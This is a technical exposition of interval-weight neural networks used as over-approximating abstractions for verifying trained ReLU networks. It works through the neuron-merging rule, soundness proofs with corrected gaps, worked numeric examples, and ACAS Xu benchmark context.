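# Interval-weight neural networks as over-approximating abstractions of trained networks

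## What an interval-weight abstraction is and what it can prove

An interval neural network (INN) is a feed-forward neural network whose weights and biases are intervals instead of single numbers, so one input can give many outputs. In formal verification, which proves statements about a system for all of its possible inputs, an INN can stand in for a larger trained network. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) proposed this use in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*. They merge the trained network's neurons into groups and give the resulting smaller network, called the abstract network, weight intervals wide enough that every input-output pair of the trained network remains possible. Any behavior that is impossible for the abstract network is therefore impossible for the trained network too, and the smaller network should be easier to check.

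### Output ranges, reachability queries and ACAS Xu

A feed-forward network computes layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Most of the work on INNs concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. Output neurons often have no ReLU, which affects what the network can compute. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a running example with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. With weights of 1 and −1, the network returns its input unchanged, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. If the output neuron also had a ReLU, the network would return 0 for every negative input.

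Two closely related verification problems for such a network start from a set of inputs, typically given as a lower and an upper limit for each input neuron. The first is to find the output range, which is the lowest and highest value each output neuron can take over that set. The second, a reachability query, is to determine whether any input in the set produces an output in a given forbidden set. Showing that none does proves safety, while any input that does is a counterexample. Output ranges settle any query about a single output. For example, if an output's maximum is 4, it cannot reach 5 or more. Ranges may not settle a query that compares outputs, because two outputs that each range from 0 to 1 need not reach every pair of values in between.

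The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified avionics hardware. 45 small neural networks can replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one advisory, either clear of conflict or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

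Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower, so it concerns the range of a single output. Another forbids the clear-of-conflict advisory when the intruder is directly ahead, which involves comparing all five outputs. Their tool proved the threshold property for 41 networks in about four and a half days of total computing time and timed out on the other four. Tools are now much faster. In the results of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN takes between 0.27 and 1.56 seconds on each of eleven consecutive ACAS Xu instances. ACAS Xu is still a convenient common benchmark, but a speed-up on it alone is now weak evidence.

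### Why exact answers get expensive

Once the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and linear programming solves the query in polynomial time. The full query is hard because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such sets, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network.

Most of these patterns never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of linear pieces by a quantity that grows as the layer width raised to the power (hidden layers × inputs). For ACAS Xu, ignoring constant factors, that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Solvers also skip nearly all of these pieces. The 41 proofs of the threshold property took about 1.5 million case splits in total.

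Skipping has limits because the reachability query is NP-complete: a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", but nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly in every case. The proof by Katz and colleagues relies on guessing an input and running the network on it, but it doesn't show that a suitable input has a short enough description to guess. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) close this gap by guessing which neurons are active and which are inactive, which leaves only a linear program to solve. They also repair the other half of the proof and show that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Froese and colleagues add that going through the linear pieces one by one is essentially the best general method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds (the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes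 exponential time).

Having fewer neurons may still help. Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time method whenever the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. An abstract ACAS Xu network with five neurons in each of its six hidden layers has 30 ReLUs, and so at most 2³⁰ (about a billion) activation patterns to check, before any are skipped.

### The interval neural network

In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's definition an INN consists of

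- layers of neurons S₀, S₁, …, Sₖ, where S₀ holds the inputs and Sₖ the outputs;
- for each edge from a neuron s in one layer to a neuron t in the next, a weight interval [Wˡ(s,t), Wᵘ(s,t)];
- for each neuron t outside the input layer, a bias interval [bˡ(t), bᵘ(t)].

An ordinary network is the special case in which every interval contains just one number.

The behavior of an INN is a relation, since one input no longer determines one output. Let v assign a number to each neuron of layer i, and v′ a number to each neuron of layer i+1. The pair (v, v′) belongs to the relation of that layer if, for every neuron t of layer i+1, there are weights w(s,t) and a bias b(t) inside their intervals such that

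v′(t) = ReLU( Σₛ w(s,t)·v(s) + b(t) ).

Composing the k layer relations gives the behavior of the whole INN. An output y is possible for an input x if some chain of layer values leads from x to y, with each step in its layer's relation. Soundness, the property that makes an abstraction useful, means that every input-output pair of the original network is also a pair of the abstract one. The formula applies ReLU to the output layer too, so values of −3 and 0 there both become 0, and a property about negative outputs needs a last layer without ReLU.

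*Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) describes an INN through its instantiations, the ordinary networks obtained by picking one number from every interval. The possible outputs for an input x are the outputs of all instantiations on x. This description agrees with the previous one because a feed-forward network uses each weight exactly once per run, so picking all the weights in advance gives the same possible outputs as picking them layer by layer. The paper also lets each layer have its own activation function, which allows output layers without ReLU.

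For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has one input x, the weight interval [1, 2] and the bias interval [−1, 0]. For x = 1, the smallest sum is 1·1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2·1 + 0 = 2, so the possible outputs fill [0, 2]. For x = 2, they fill [1, 4]. For x = −1, every choice of weight and bias gives a negative sum, so the only output is 0. The instantiation with weight 1.5 and bias −0.5 outputs 1, 2.5 and 0 on these three inputs, all within the computed ranges.

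Now suppose that the original network is a neuron that computes ReLU(3 − x) for inputs from 1 to 2. Its output falls from 2 to 1 over this range, while the outputs of the INN run from x − 1 up to 2x. The value 3 − x always lies between these bounds, so the INN covers the original on these inputs. Yet no single instantiation matches the original over the whole range, because with a positive weight the output never falls as x rises. Matching it at x = 1 requires weight 2 and bias 0, and matching it at x = 2 requires weight 1 and bias −1. Soundness requires only that some instantiation match at each input, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's definition allows a different one each time, so the original need not be one of the INN's instantiations.

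Interval weights may make the small network harder to analyse than its size suggests, because an unknown weight now multiplies an unknown value. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that if two edges may share one uncertain weight, the query becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most researchers believe that problem is harder than anything in NP. Wurm leaves open the case in which every edge has its own interval, as in an INN.

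The reachability query for a ReLU INN is NP-complete, so replacing many neurons with a few that have interval weights does not move the problem into a harder class. The query is in NP because guessing the sign of every neuron's value and which neurons are active leaves a linear program, as it does for an ordinary network. If a value v is positive, its product with a weight from [l, u] can be any number from l·v to u·v, and if v is negative, any number from u·v to l·v. Both bounds are linear in v, and nothing else restricts the product because no other edge uses that weight.

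### A one-sided verdict

If the abstract network cannot reach the forbidden set, neither can the original, which completes the proof, but if the abstract network can reach it, the original may or may not. The same is true of the method in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020), which builds its smaller networks differently. When the approximation is too coarse, the verifier may return a spurious counterexample, a violation that the original network does not produce.

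The neuron above illustrates each outcome. For inputs from 1 to 2, the INN can output anything from 0 to 4, while the original, ReLU(3 − x), outputs only values from 1 to 2.

If outputs of 5 or more are forbidden, the INN proves the original safe. If outputs of 3 or more are forbidden, a verifier may report that the INN reaches 4 at x = 2. This is a false alarm, because the original gives 1 there and never exceeds 2. If outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden, the verifier may well report the same point. The original's output of 1 there is allowed, but at x = 1 it gives 2, which is a real violation. Running the original on the reported input can therefore confirm a violation, but it can't show that the network is safe, because a violation may occur at another input. After a false alarm, the next step is to split some groups again and repeat the query on the larger, more precise abstract network.

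The guarantee also covers only statements that something never happens. The abstract network may be able to issue a "strong left" advisory in a situation where the original network cannot.

The analysis of the abstract network need not be exact. Any method that overestimates its set of possible outputs also overestimates the original network's, so if the overestimate contains no forbidden outputs, the property is still proved for the original. However, an inexact analysis produces more false alarms.

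### Intervals on weights and intervals on values

Intervals are more commonly used in neural network verification for box propagation, which is easy to confuse with interval-weight abstraction. Box propagation takes an ordinary network and one set of inputs, and computes an interval for the value of every neuron, layer by layer. For inputs from 1 to 2, a neuron with weight 2 and bias −1 gets the interval [1, 3]. For inputs from 5 to 6, the interval has to be recomputed and is [9, 11]. The network stays the same size, and the intervals apply only to the input set used to compute them.

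Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal compute an INN's intervals from the original network's weights and biases without using any input set, so one INN can serve for every query about that network. They contrast this with earlier methods, which propagate a set of values through the given network. Their method builds a new network, which those earlier methods can then analyse. Box propagation, for example, can be run on an INN.

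Some constructions fall in between. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons using bounds on their values, which it computes for one particular query. Over a small input set, these bounds can be far narrower than any the weights alone would justify, which makes the method attractive. However, the smaller network is valid only for the inputs of that query, so checking ten properties of the same network requires building ten abstractions.

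### Earlier interval-weight networks

Networks with interval weights existed long before anyone used them to shrink a network for verification. Ishibuchi, Okada and Tanaka (1992), in *A Neural Network with Interval Weights*, trained one by comparing its output intervals with target intervals, and applied it to fuzzy regression. Kwon, Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1994), in *Neural Networks with Interval Weights for Nonlinear Mappings of Interval Vectors*, already used the name "interval neural networks" for networks that learn to map interval inputs to interval outputs. In this line of work, an interval's width represents uncertainty about the data or the model. Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024), in *CreINNs*, trace this approach through two decades of work, mostly on regression, and extend it to classification. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty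 Quantification* (2026) still uses "INN" in this older sense, for a network with interval weights inside a model of a physical system.

*Interval Neural Networks* (Oala, Heiss and colleagues, 2020) describes the construction most similar to the verification INN. The method keeps the architecture of a trained network and widens each weight into an interval that must contain the original weight. Training then adjusts the intervals, with a penalty for every target value outside the output interval and a smaller penalty for width. The output interval always contains the original network's prediction, so in that respect the construction is as sound as an abstraction. But the interval network has as many neurons as the original, and its output intervals are meant to contain the true answer, which they do with high probability but not certainty (89% of the time in a test on blurred one-dimensional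 signals).

The output also means something different. In the uncertainty literature, INNs are evaluated with interval arithmetic, so the output is a box, with one independent interval per output neuron. For example, a hidden neuron with weight interval [0, 1] and no bias might feed two output neurons, each with a weight of exactly 1. For the input 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for both outputs and allows every combination of values. Under Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's definition, the hidden neuron takes one value t in any given run and both outputs equal t, so the INN cannot produce a pair such as (0.9, 0.1), even though the box contains it.

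## Merging neurons and setting the interval weights

In the construction that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal first published at NeurIPS in 2019, the user chooses only which neurons to merge. The interval weights then come from taking the minimums and maximums of the original weights and multiplying by group sizes.

### The merging rule

The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a partition. Divide the neurons of each hidden layer into groups, and leave every input and output neuron in a group of its own. Each group becomes one neuron of the abstract network.
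2. Set the weights. For a group A and a group B in the next layer, take the interval hull of the weights on all edges from A to B, which runs from the smallest to the largest. Multiply both ends by |A|, the number of neurons in the source group.
3. Set the biases. For each group B, take the interval hull of its neurons' biases, without multiplying.

In symbols, the edge from A to B gets the weight interval

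[ |A| · min w(s,t), |A| · max w(s,t) ],

where s runs over the neurons of A and t over those of B, and B gets the bias interval [min b(t), max b(t)]. If A and B each contain a single neuron, the interval contains only the original weight, so any part of the network that the user leaves unmerged stays exact. Input and output neurons have to stay unmerged because the abstract network must accept the same inputs and answer questions about the same outputs.

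The rule works with any partition of the hidden layers, and there are about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ ways to divide a single layer of 50 neurons into eight groups. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal chose partitions at random in their experiments. One reviewer of their paper asked them to compare partitioning schemes, and another asked for the strategies to be stated explicitly, but the authors left the question to future work.

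In their worked example, two neurons feed two neurons in the next layer. The weights into the first target are 7 and 10, and the weights into the second are 8 and 11. Merging each pair into one neuron leaves a single edge. The hull of the four weights is [7, 11], which is multiplied by two because the source group has two neurons, so the new weight interval is [14, 22].

Merging one side at a time gives the same result and makes it easier to see where the factor comes from. Merging only the two sources gives the first target the interval 2·[7, 10] = [14, 20] and the second target 2·[8, 11] = [16, 22]. Merging the two targets then takes the hull of these intervals, [14, 22], with no further multiplication. A target neuron sums the contributions of its sources, so replacing two sources with one removes a term, and the factor makes up for it. Merging targets removes no terms, so the merged interval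 only has to contain the intervals of both original targets. Biases need no factor either, because each target neuron adds its bias only once.

Sotoudeh and Thakur write the rule in terms of matrices. The weight matrix has one row per target neuron and one column per source neuron, and the partition cuts it into blocks. Each block becomes a single interval, from its smallest entry to its largest, multiplied by the number of columns in the block. They have no separate rule for biases, because a bias is equivalent to a weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1. If this neuron stays in a group of its own, its factor is 1, and the weight rule gives the interval from the smallest bias to the largest in each group of target neurons.

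### Why the hull alone is not enough

The multiplication is necessary even though the hull already contains every original weight. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal show this with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, in which every weight is 1. For the input 1, both hidden neurons have the value 1 and the output is 2.

If we merge the two hidden neurons using only the hull, the weights into and out of the merged neuron are both 1. Both intervals have zero width, so the abstract network can only output 1. A verifier could then wrongly conclude that the output stays below 1.5 for this input, although the original network returns 2. With the factor, the outgoing weight is 2, and the abstract network correctly outputs 2.

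The factor works because the merged neuron can take the average of its group's values, and the average times the number of neurons is the sum. The factor also widens the interval, and most of that width is hard to avoid. In the example, the weights into the first target are 7 and 10. If only the second source is active, with the value 1, the target receives 10 and the average of the two sources is 0.5, so the merged edge needs a weight of 20. If only the first source is active, with the value 1, the target receives 7 and the merged edge needs a weight of 14. The interval [14, 20] therefore cannot be narrower as long as the merged neuron carries the average and either source may be inactive.

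Sotoudeh and Thakur use a small example to show why the abstract network needs whole intervals and not just a list of the original weights. Their network has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1, and three outputs without ReLU. The first output is the sum of the two hidden values, and the other two are the hidden values themselves. For x = 1, the hidden values are 1 and 0, so the outputs are (1, 1, 0).

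Merging the hidden neurons gives an incoming weight of [−1, 1] and outgoing weights of exactly 2, [0, 2] and [0, 2]. To reproduce the output (1, 1, 0), the incoming weight has to be 0.5, which gives the merged neuron the value 0.5, and the outgoing weights have to be 2, 2 and 0. The original network has no weight of 0.5. If the incoming weight could only be 1 or −1, the merged neuron would have the value 1 or 0, and the first output would be 2 or 0 instead of 1.

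### An example with four hidden neurons

The following network is small enough to check by hand and still shows most of what can go wrong. It has one input x between 0 and 1, four hidden ReLU neurons, and one output neuron without ReLU. The hidden neurons have incoming weights 1, 1, 3 and 3 and outgoing weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. All biases are 0. Because x is never negative, the ReLUs change nothing, and the hidden values are x, x, 3x and 3x. The output is

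x + x − 3x − 3x = −4x,

which ranges from −4 to 0.

Suppose all four hidden neurons are merged into one. The incoming weights are 1, 1, 3 and 3, so their hull is [1, 3]. Their source is the single input neuron, so the hull is multiplied by 1 and the weight interval is [1, 3]. The outgoing weights have hull [−1, 1]. Their source group has four neurons, so the hull is multiplied by 4 and the weight interval is [−4, 4].

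The abstract network can still produce the original output. The four hidden values average 2x, and the merged neuron takes this value when its incoming weight is 2. An outgoing weight of −2 then gives −4x. Without the factor, the outgoing weight would be at least −1 and the merged neuron's value at most 3x. For x = 1, the output could then not fall below −3, so the abstract network would exclude the true output of −4.

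The abstraction is also very loose. For x = 1, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 give an output of 12, though the original network's output is never positive. Most of this looseness comes from merging neurons whose outgoing weights have opposite signs. Multiplying the hull [−1, 1] by the group size increases its width from 2 to 8.

A different partition, which merges the first neuron with the second and the third with the fourth, avoids the problem. The two abstract neurons have incoming weights of exactly 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of exactly 2 and −2, so the output is 2x − 6x = −4x. This abstract network has half as many hidden neurons as the original and loses no precision.

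*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) covers exact merging of this kind, where all neurons in a group have the same value. Trained networks probably contain few such neurons. *DeepAbstract* (2020) therefore merges neurons whose values are close on a dataset, keeping one neuron and adding the other's outgoing weight to its own. The smaller network has ordinary weights instead of intervals, but its output can differ from the original's, so a proof about it needs a separate error bound before it applies to the original.

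### Merging in several steps

The merging rule also applies to a network that already has interval weights, with the minimum taken over the lower ends of the intervals and the maximum over the upper ends. A program can therefore merge two neurons, check the result, and merge again. Each merge is sound, but under the original rule the final intervals depend on the order of the merges.

If three hidden neurons each have an outgoing weight of 1 to the same output, merging all three at once gives a weight of 3·1 = 3. Merging only the first two gives a neuron with outgoing weight 2. When this neuron is then merged with the third, the hull of their weights is [1, 2], and the rule multiplies it by the number of source neurons, 2, to give [2, 4]. The final partition is the same, but merging in two steps gives an interval of width 2 instead of 0 because the second step counts the merged neuron as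 one neuron when it already stands for two.

The interval widens quickly as the chain grows. Adding a fourth neuron with weight 1 turns [2, 4] into [2, 8], and after n neurons the interval is [2, 2ⁿ⁻¹]. For a layer of 50 neurons, the upper end would be about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, while the correct weight is 50. However, merging four neurons as two pairs, and then merging the pairs, gives exactly 4. The order has no effect as long as each merge combines neurons that represent the same number of original neurons.

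In the four-neuron example, merging the two pairs and then merging the results gives an outgoing weight of [−4, 4], the same as merging all four neurons at once. Merging the neurons one at a time, in the order listed, gives 2, then [−2, 4], and finally [−4, 8].

Lal and Prabhakar (2023), in *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, solve this by storing the group sizes separately. In their annotated interval neural network, every neuron s carries a whole number L(s), which says how many original neurons it stands for. In the original network, every L(s) is 1. Merging a group adds up the numbers of its members, takes the plain hull of the weights, and takes the plain hull of the biases. The factor moves from the construction of the network to its evaluation, where a neuron t with activation function act gets the value

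v′(t) = act( Σₛ w(s,t)·L(s)·v(s) + b(t) ).

Their definition also lets neurons have different activation functions, and requires all neurons in a group to have the same one.

For the three neurons with outgoing weight 1, the first merge now gives a neuron with L = 2 and weight 1. The second gives L = 3 and weight 1, so the neuron contributes three times its value, just as if all three had merged at once. This works in general because sums and hulls don't depend on the order of computation. The abstract network therefore depends only on the partition. Lal and Prabhakar wanted this property so that they could refine an abstraction without tracking how they had reached it.

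Uniqueness doesn't always mean narrower intervals. Suppose the three outgoing weights are 1, 1 and 2. With annotations, the result is L = 3 and the weight interval [1, 2], which together act like [3, 6]. With the original rule, merging the first two neurons gives a weight of 2, equal to the third neuron's weight, so the second merge gives 2·2 = 4 with no width. This is still sound because the merged neuron now represents a weighted average, with half of the weight on the third neuron, and its incoming interval is wide enough to allow that. The original rule can therefore give narrower intervals by chance, but when the outgoing weights are nearly equal, as a good partition would try to ensure, its uneven merging makes them wider.

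When a program merges the original network only once, the two versions describe the same behavior, because multiplying the hull by the group size before or after choosing a weight makes no difference. A program therefore doesn't need the annotations if it keeps the original weights and recomputes every interval from them after each change of partition. It has to keep those weights anyway to split groups again, since a hull records only the extremes.

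The order of merging may affect published comparisons. In *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) implemented the 2019 rule by merging random pairs of neurons and found the resulting bounds extremely loose. They don't mention group sizes in their description of the algorithm. If their program multiplied by 2 at every merge, some of the looseness came from the order of the merges, and applying the rule directly to the final partition could have given tighter bounds.

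### How much smaller the network becomes

Two neighboring hidden layers of 50 neurons each, as in ACAS Xu, have 2,500 weights between them. Merging each layer into eight groups replaces these weights with 8 × 8 = 64 intervals. Each interval needs two numbers, for a total of 128. For example, *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks* (Bondalakunta and Prabhakar, 2023) represents an interval weight matrix as two ordinary matrices, one with the lower ends and one with the upper ends.

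| | Original, 50 × 50 | Abstract, 8 × 8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 16 | 6.25 times |
| Weights between the layers | 2,500 numbers | 64 intervals, 128 endpoints | 19.5 times |
| Biases | 100 numbers | 16 intervals, 32 endpoints | 3.1 times |
| All weights and biases | 2,600 numbers | 160 endpoints | 16.25 times |

The annotated variant adds one whole number per neuron, which brings the 160 numbers to 176.

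The number of weights falls much faster than the number of neurons because it depends on the product of the two layer sizes. Merging adjacent layers of m and n neurons into p and q groups replaces m·n weights with 2·p·q interval endpoints. Because of the factor of 2, a mild reduction saves no storage. Going from 50 neurons per layer to 35 leaves 2,450 endpoints, slightly fewer than the original 2,500 weights, but going from 50 to 36 leaves 2,592. A program could reduce this number by storing a single weight for each edge between unmerged neurons.

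A full ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights and 305 biases. Merging each hidden layer into eight groups reduces these to 400 weight intervals and 53 bias intervals, which have 906 endpoints in total. For an exact solver, the reduction from 300 ReLUs to 48 matters more than the saved storage, since the original network is already tiny by modern standards.

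## Proving that no behavior of a ReLU network is lost

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the merging rule is sound for every partition that leaves the input and output neurons unmerged, meaning that each input-output pair of the original network is also one of the abstract network. The theorem doesn't restrict the size of the groups, the similarity of the merged neurons, or the set of inputs. A bad partition can make the abstract network useless for verification, but any safety property proved for the abstract network still holds for the original.

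The original and abstract networks have different numbers of hidden neurons, so a run of the original has no obvious counterpart in the abstract one. To relate them, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal take the values of one layer in an original run and let each abstract neuron take any value from the smallest to the largest in its group. Together these ranges form a box. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example with the layer values 5, 6, 11, 2 and 1, where the first and third neurons form one group and the other three form another. The first abstract neuron can then take any value from 5 to 11, and the second any value from 1 to 6. The group means, 8 and 3, are one point in this box.

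The main lemma covers a single layer. If the original network maps the layer values v to the next layer's values v′, then the abstract network can reach every point in the box of v′ from some point in the box of v. The proof shows the slightly stronger result that this starting point can always be the one where each abstract neuron has the mean of its group's values. The proof first merges the source neurons and then the target neurons.

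### Merging the source neurons

A group of n source neurons with values v₁, …, vₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ to one target contributes w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ to that target. After the merge, a single neuron with the mean value v̄ has to contribute the same amount through a single weight w. The proof must show that w lies in the interval from n·min wᵢ to n·max wᵢ.

Suppose that none of the values is negative and at least one is positive. Then v̄ is positive, and the weight has to be

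w = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / v̄ = n · (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ).

The last fraction is an average of the wᵢ, weighted by the values of their neurons. This average lies between the smallest and largest wᵢ, so n times the average lies in the interval.

If the mean is 0, the formula would divide by zero. But non-negative values with a mean of 0 must all be 0, so both the group and the merged neuron contribute nothing, whatever weight the merged neuron uses. This is common in practice because it happens whenever all neurons in a group are inactive.

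In the worked example from the merging rule, the two sources have weights 7 and 10 into the first target and 8 and 11 into the second. If the sources have the values 1 and 3, the targets receive 7 + 30 = 37 and 8 + 33 = 41. The mean of the sources is 2, so the merged neuron needs the weights 18.5 and 20.5, which lie in the intervals [14, 20] and [16, 22]. The same mean works for both targets because each has its own edge from the merged neuron, so its weight can be chosen separately. With the biases unchanged, every target then gets exactly its original value.

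### Merging the target neurons

For a group of target neurons, let z₁ be the smallest of their sums before ReLU and z₂ the largest. ReLU is non-decreasing, so the smallest and largest values in the group after ReLU are ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂).

The merged neuron's intervals contain the incoming weights and biases of both these neurons, and also any mixture of them. A mixture that takes a share α from the neuron with the largest sum and 1 − α from the neuron with the smallest produces the sum

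(1 − α)·z₁ + α·z₂.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the sum takes every value from z₁ to z₂, so its ReLU takes every value from ReLU(z₁) to ReLU(z₂). The merged neuron can therefore take any value between the smallest and the largest in its group. This holds for source values of any sign.

In the example, with no biases, the merged target can take any value from 37 to 41. An equal mixture gives the weight 19.5, which is inside the merged interval [14, 22], and the value 19.5 · 2 = 39, which is the mean of the two targets.

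When one of the targets is inactive, the weights may need to be mixed in a different proportion from the values. Suppose the two sums are −2 and 4, so the values are 0 and 4, and the merged neuron should have the value 1. That is a quarter of the way from 0 to 4, but mixing the weights with α = 1/4 gives the sum −0.5 and the value 0. The correct share is α = 1/2, which gives the sum 1. In general, a positive value y requires α = (y − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁), where z₁ and z₂ are the two sums. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal mix weights in the same proportion as values, which is right only if neither sum is negative, and they don't mention in their short remark on the mixed case that the proportion changes. This gap is easy to fill and doesn't affect the result.

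### From one layer to the whole network

Suppose the original network maps the input x to the output y. The box of the last layer contains only y because the output neurons are unmerged. By the lemma, the abstract network can reach y from some point in the previous layer's box, and it can reach that point from some point in the box of the layer before that. Repeating this step leads back to the input layer, whose box contains only x. These points form a chain of abstract layer values from x to y, so (x, y) is a behavior of the abstract network.

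Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the theorem for a network that may already have interval weights. The proof is the same, because any run uses one number from each interval, and the new hull contains these numbers. Merging in several steps is therefore also sound.

The theorem assumes a ReLU on every layer, including the last, but the output neurons don't need one. The averaging argument shows that their sums are reproduced exactly, whatever function comes next, and they stay unmerged, so they don't need the mixing argument. The four-neuron example depends on omitting the final ReLU because its output is negative.

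### The missing condition

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the averaging proposition for all real numbers, but it is false in that form. For example, the values 1 and −1 with weights 1 and 0 contribute 1·1 + 0·(−1) = 1, but their mean is 0, and no weight multiplied by 0 gives 1.

Excluding a mean of 0 would not be enough. With the values 3 and −1 and the same weights, 1 and 0, the contribution is 3 and the mean is 1, so the merged neuron would need a weight of 3, but the interval only goes up to 2. The printed proof bounds the contribution by replacing every weight with the largest one, assuming this can't lower the sum. Here the replacement changes the second weight from 0 to 1, which lowers the sum from 3 to 2 because the second value is negative.

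The single-layer lemma has the same defect, since it also allows arbitrary layer values. Suppose the sources again have values 1 and −1 and feed two ReLU targets, the first with weights 1 and 0 and the second with weights 0 and −1. Both targets then have value 1. Merging the sources gives the weight intervals [0, 2] for the first target and [−2, 0] for the second. If the merged neuron's value is zero or positive, the second target is 0, and if it is negative, the first target is 0. The abstract layer therefore can't produce the pair (1, 1) from any value of the merged neuron, including the mean.

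The theorem is still correct. Hidden neurons in a ReLU network never have negative values, so the averaging argument works for every group of them. Inputs may be negative, but each input neuron is in its own group, so the mean is the neuron's value and the original weight still works. The condition is a problem only when a group of several neurons includes any that can be negative, as with some other activation functions.

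None of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper mentioned the missing condition, and one wrote that they had not checked the proofs. In later work by the same group, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar restrict their lemma on inequalities with interval weights to non-negative variables. They do so for essentially the same reason, because a larger weight gives a larger product only if the variable isn't negative. Machine-checkable proofs would catch missing conditions like the one in the earlier paper, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) pursues such proofs for another kind of abstraction.

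### Building an instantiation for each input

Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof is easier to follow because it works forward through the layers and specifies the weights. For a given input, they construct an instantiation of the abstract network where every neuron in every layer has the mean value of the original neurons merged into it. The output neurons are not merged, so their values equal the original outputs.

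For each layer, the construction goes as follows:

1. Divide each source neuron's value by the total of its group and multiply by the group size. Multiplying the group mean by these factors gives back the original values. For the values 1 and 3, the factors are 0.5 and 1.5, and the mean of 2 becomes 1 and 3 again.
2. Apply the original weights to the recovered values, which gives the original sum for every target neuron.
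3. For each target group, compute the mean of its values after ReLU. Then find a sum z, between the smallest and largest sum in the group, for which ReLU(z) equals this mean. There always is one, because ReLU is continuous.
4. Mix the incoming weights of the targets with the smallest and largest sums so that the merged neuron's sum is z.

Together, these steps give one number for each abstract edge. That number is the size of the source group times a weighted average of the original weights between the two groups, so it lies in the interval given by the merging rule. Biases again count as weights from a constant neuron.

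The four-neuron example has incoming weights 1, 1, 3 and 3, outgoing weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, and no biases. Merging all four neurons gives the intervals [1, 3] and [−4, 4]. For x = 1, the hidden sums are 1, 1, 3 and 3. ReLU leaves them unchanged, and their mean is 2. The smallest sum is 1 and the largest is 3, so an equal mixture of the two incoming weights gives

½·1 + ½·3 = 2,

and the merged neuron has the value 2·1 = 2.

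The four hidden values add up to 8, so the neurons have shares of 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8. The average of the outgoing weights with these shares is

1/8 + 1/8 − 3/8 − 3/8 = −1/2.

Multiplying by the group size of 4 gives an outgoing weight of −2, and the output is −2·2 = −4, the same as in the original network.

As printed, Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm divides by zero in two cases. Step 1 divides by the group total, which is 0 when the whole group is inactive. Step 4 divides by the difference between the largest and smallest sums, which is 0 when all the sums are equal. A group with a single neuron always has this second problem, so the printed algorithm fails at the output layer of every network. A simple fix is to use equal shares for an inactive group, since it contributes nothing anyway, and the incoming weights of any one neuron for a group with equal sums.

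The proof that step 3 is possible also has a misprint, in both the extended version and the Sotoudeh and Thakur conference version. The equation sets ReLU(z) equal to the mean of the sums, instead of the mean after applying ReLU to each sum. For the sums −2 and 4, the printed equation gives 1, while the correct mean is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The equation in the lemma itself is correct.

### No single small network replaces the original

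The constructed network is guaranteed to match the original only on the input used to construct it. In the four-neuron example, the weights 2 and −2 happen to work for every x from 0 to 1, because all the hidden values grow in proportion to x and their shares never change. With a small change to the example, the same weights no longer work for every x.

If the third and fourth hidden neurons have a bias of −1, the hidden values become x, x, ReLU(3x − 1) and ReLU(3x − 1), and the output becomes 2x − 2·ReLU(3x − 1). Merging all four neurons gives the same weight intervals as before and a bias interval of [−1, 0].

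| Input x | Hidden values | Mean | Outgoing weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | any | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/6 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3/2 | −4/3 | −2 |

An incoming weight of 2 and a bias of −0.5 give the merged neuron the right value for all four inputs, but the outgoing weight has to differ between inputs. At x = 1/3, only the first two neurons are active, and both have an outgoing weight of 1, so the merged outgoing weight must be at the top of its interval. At x = 1, the other two neurons make up most of the total, so the merged outgoing weight must be negative.

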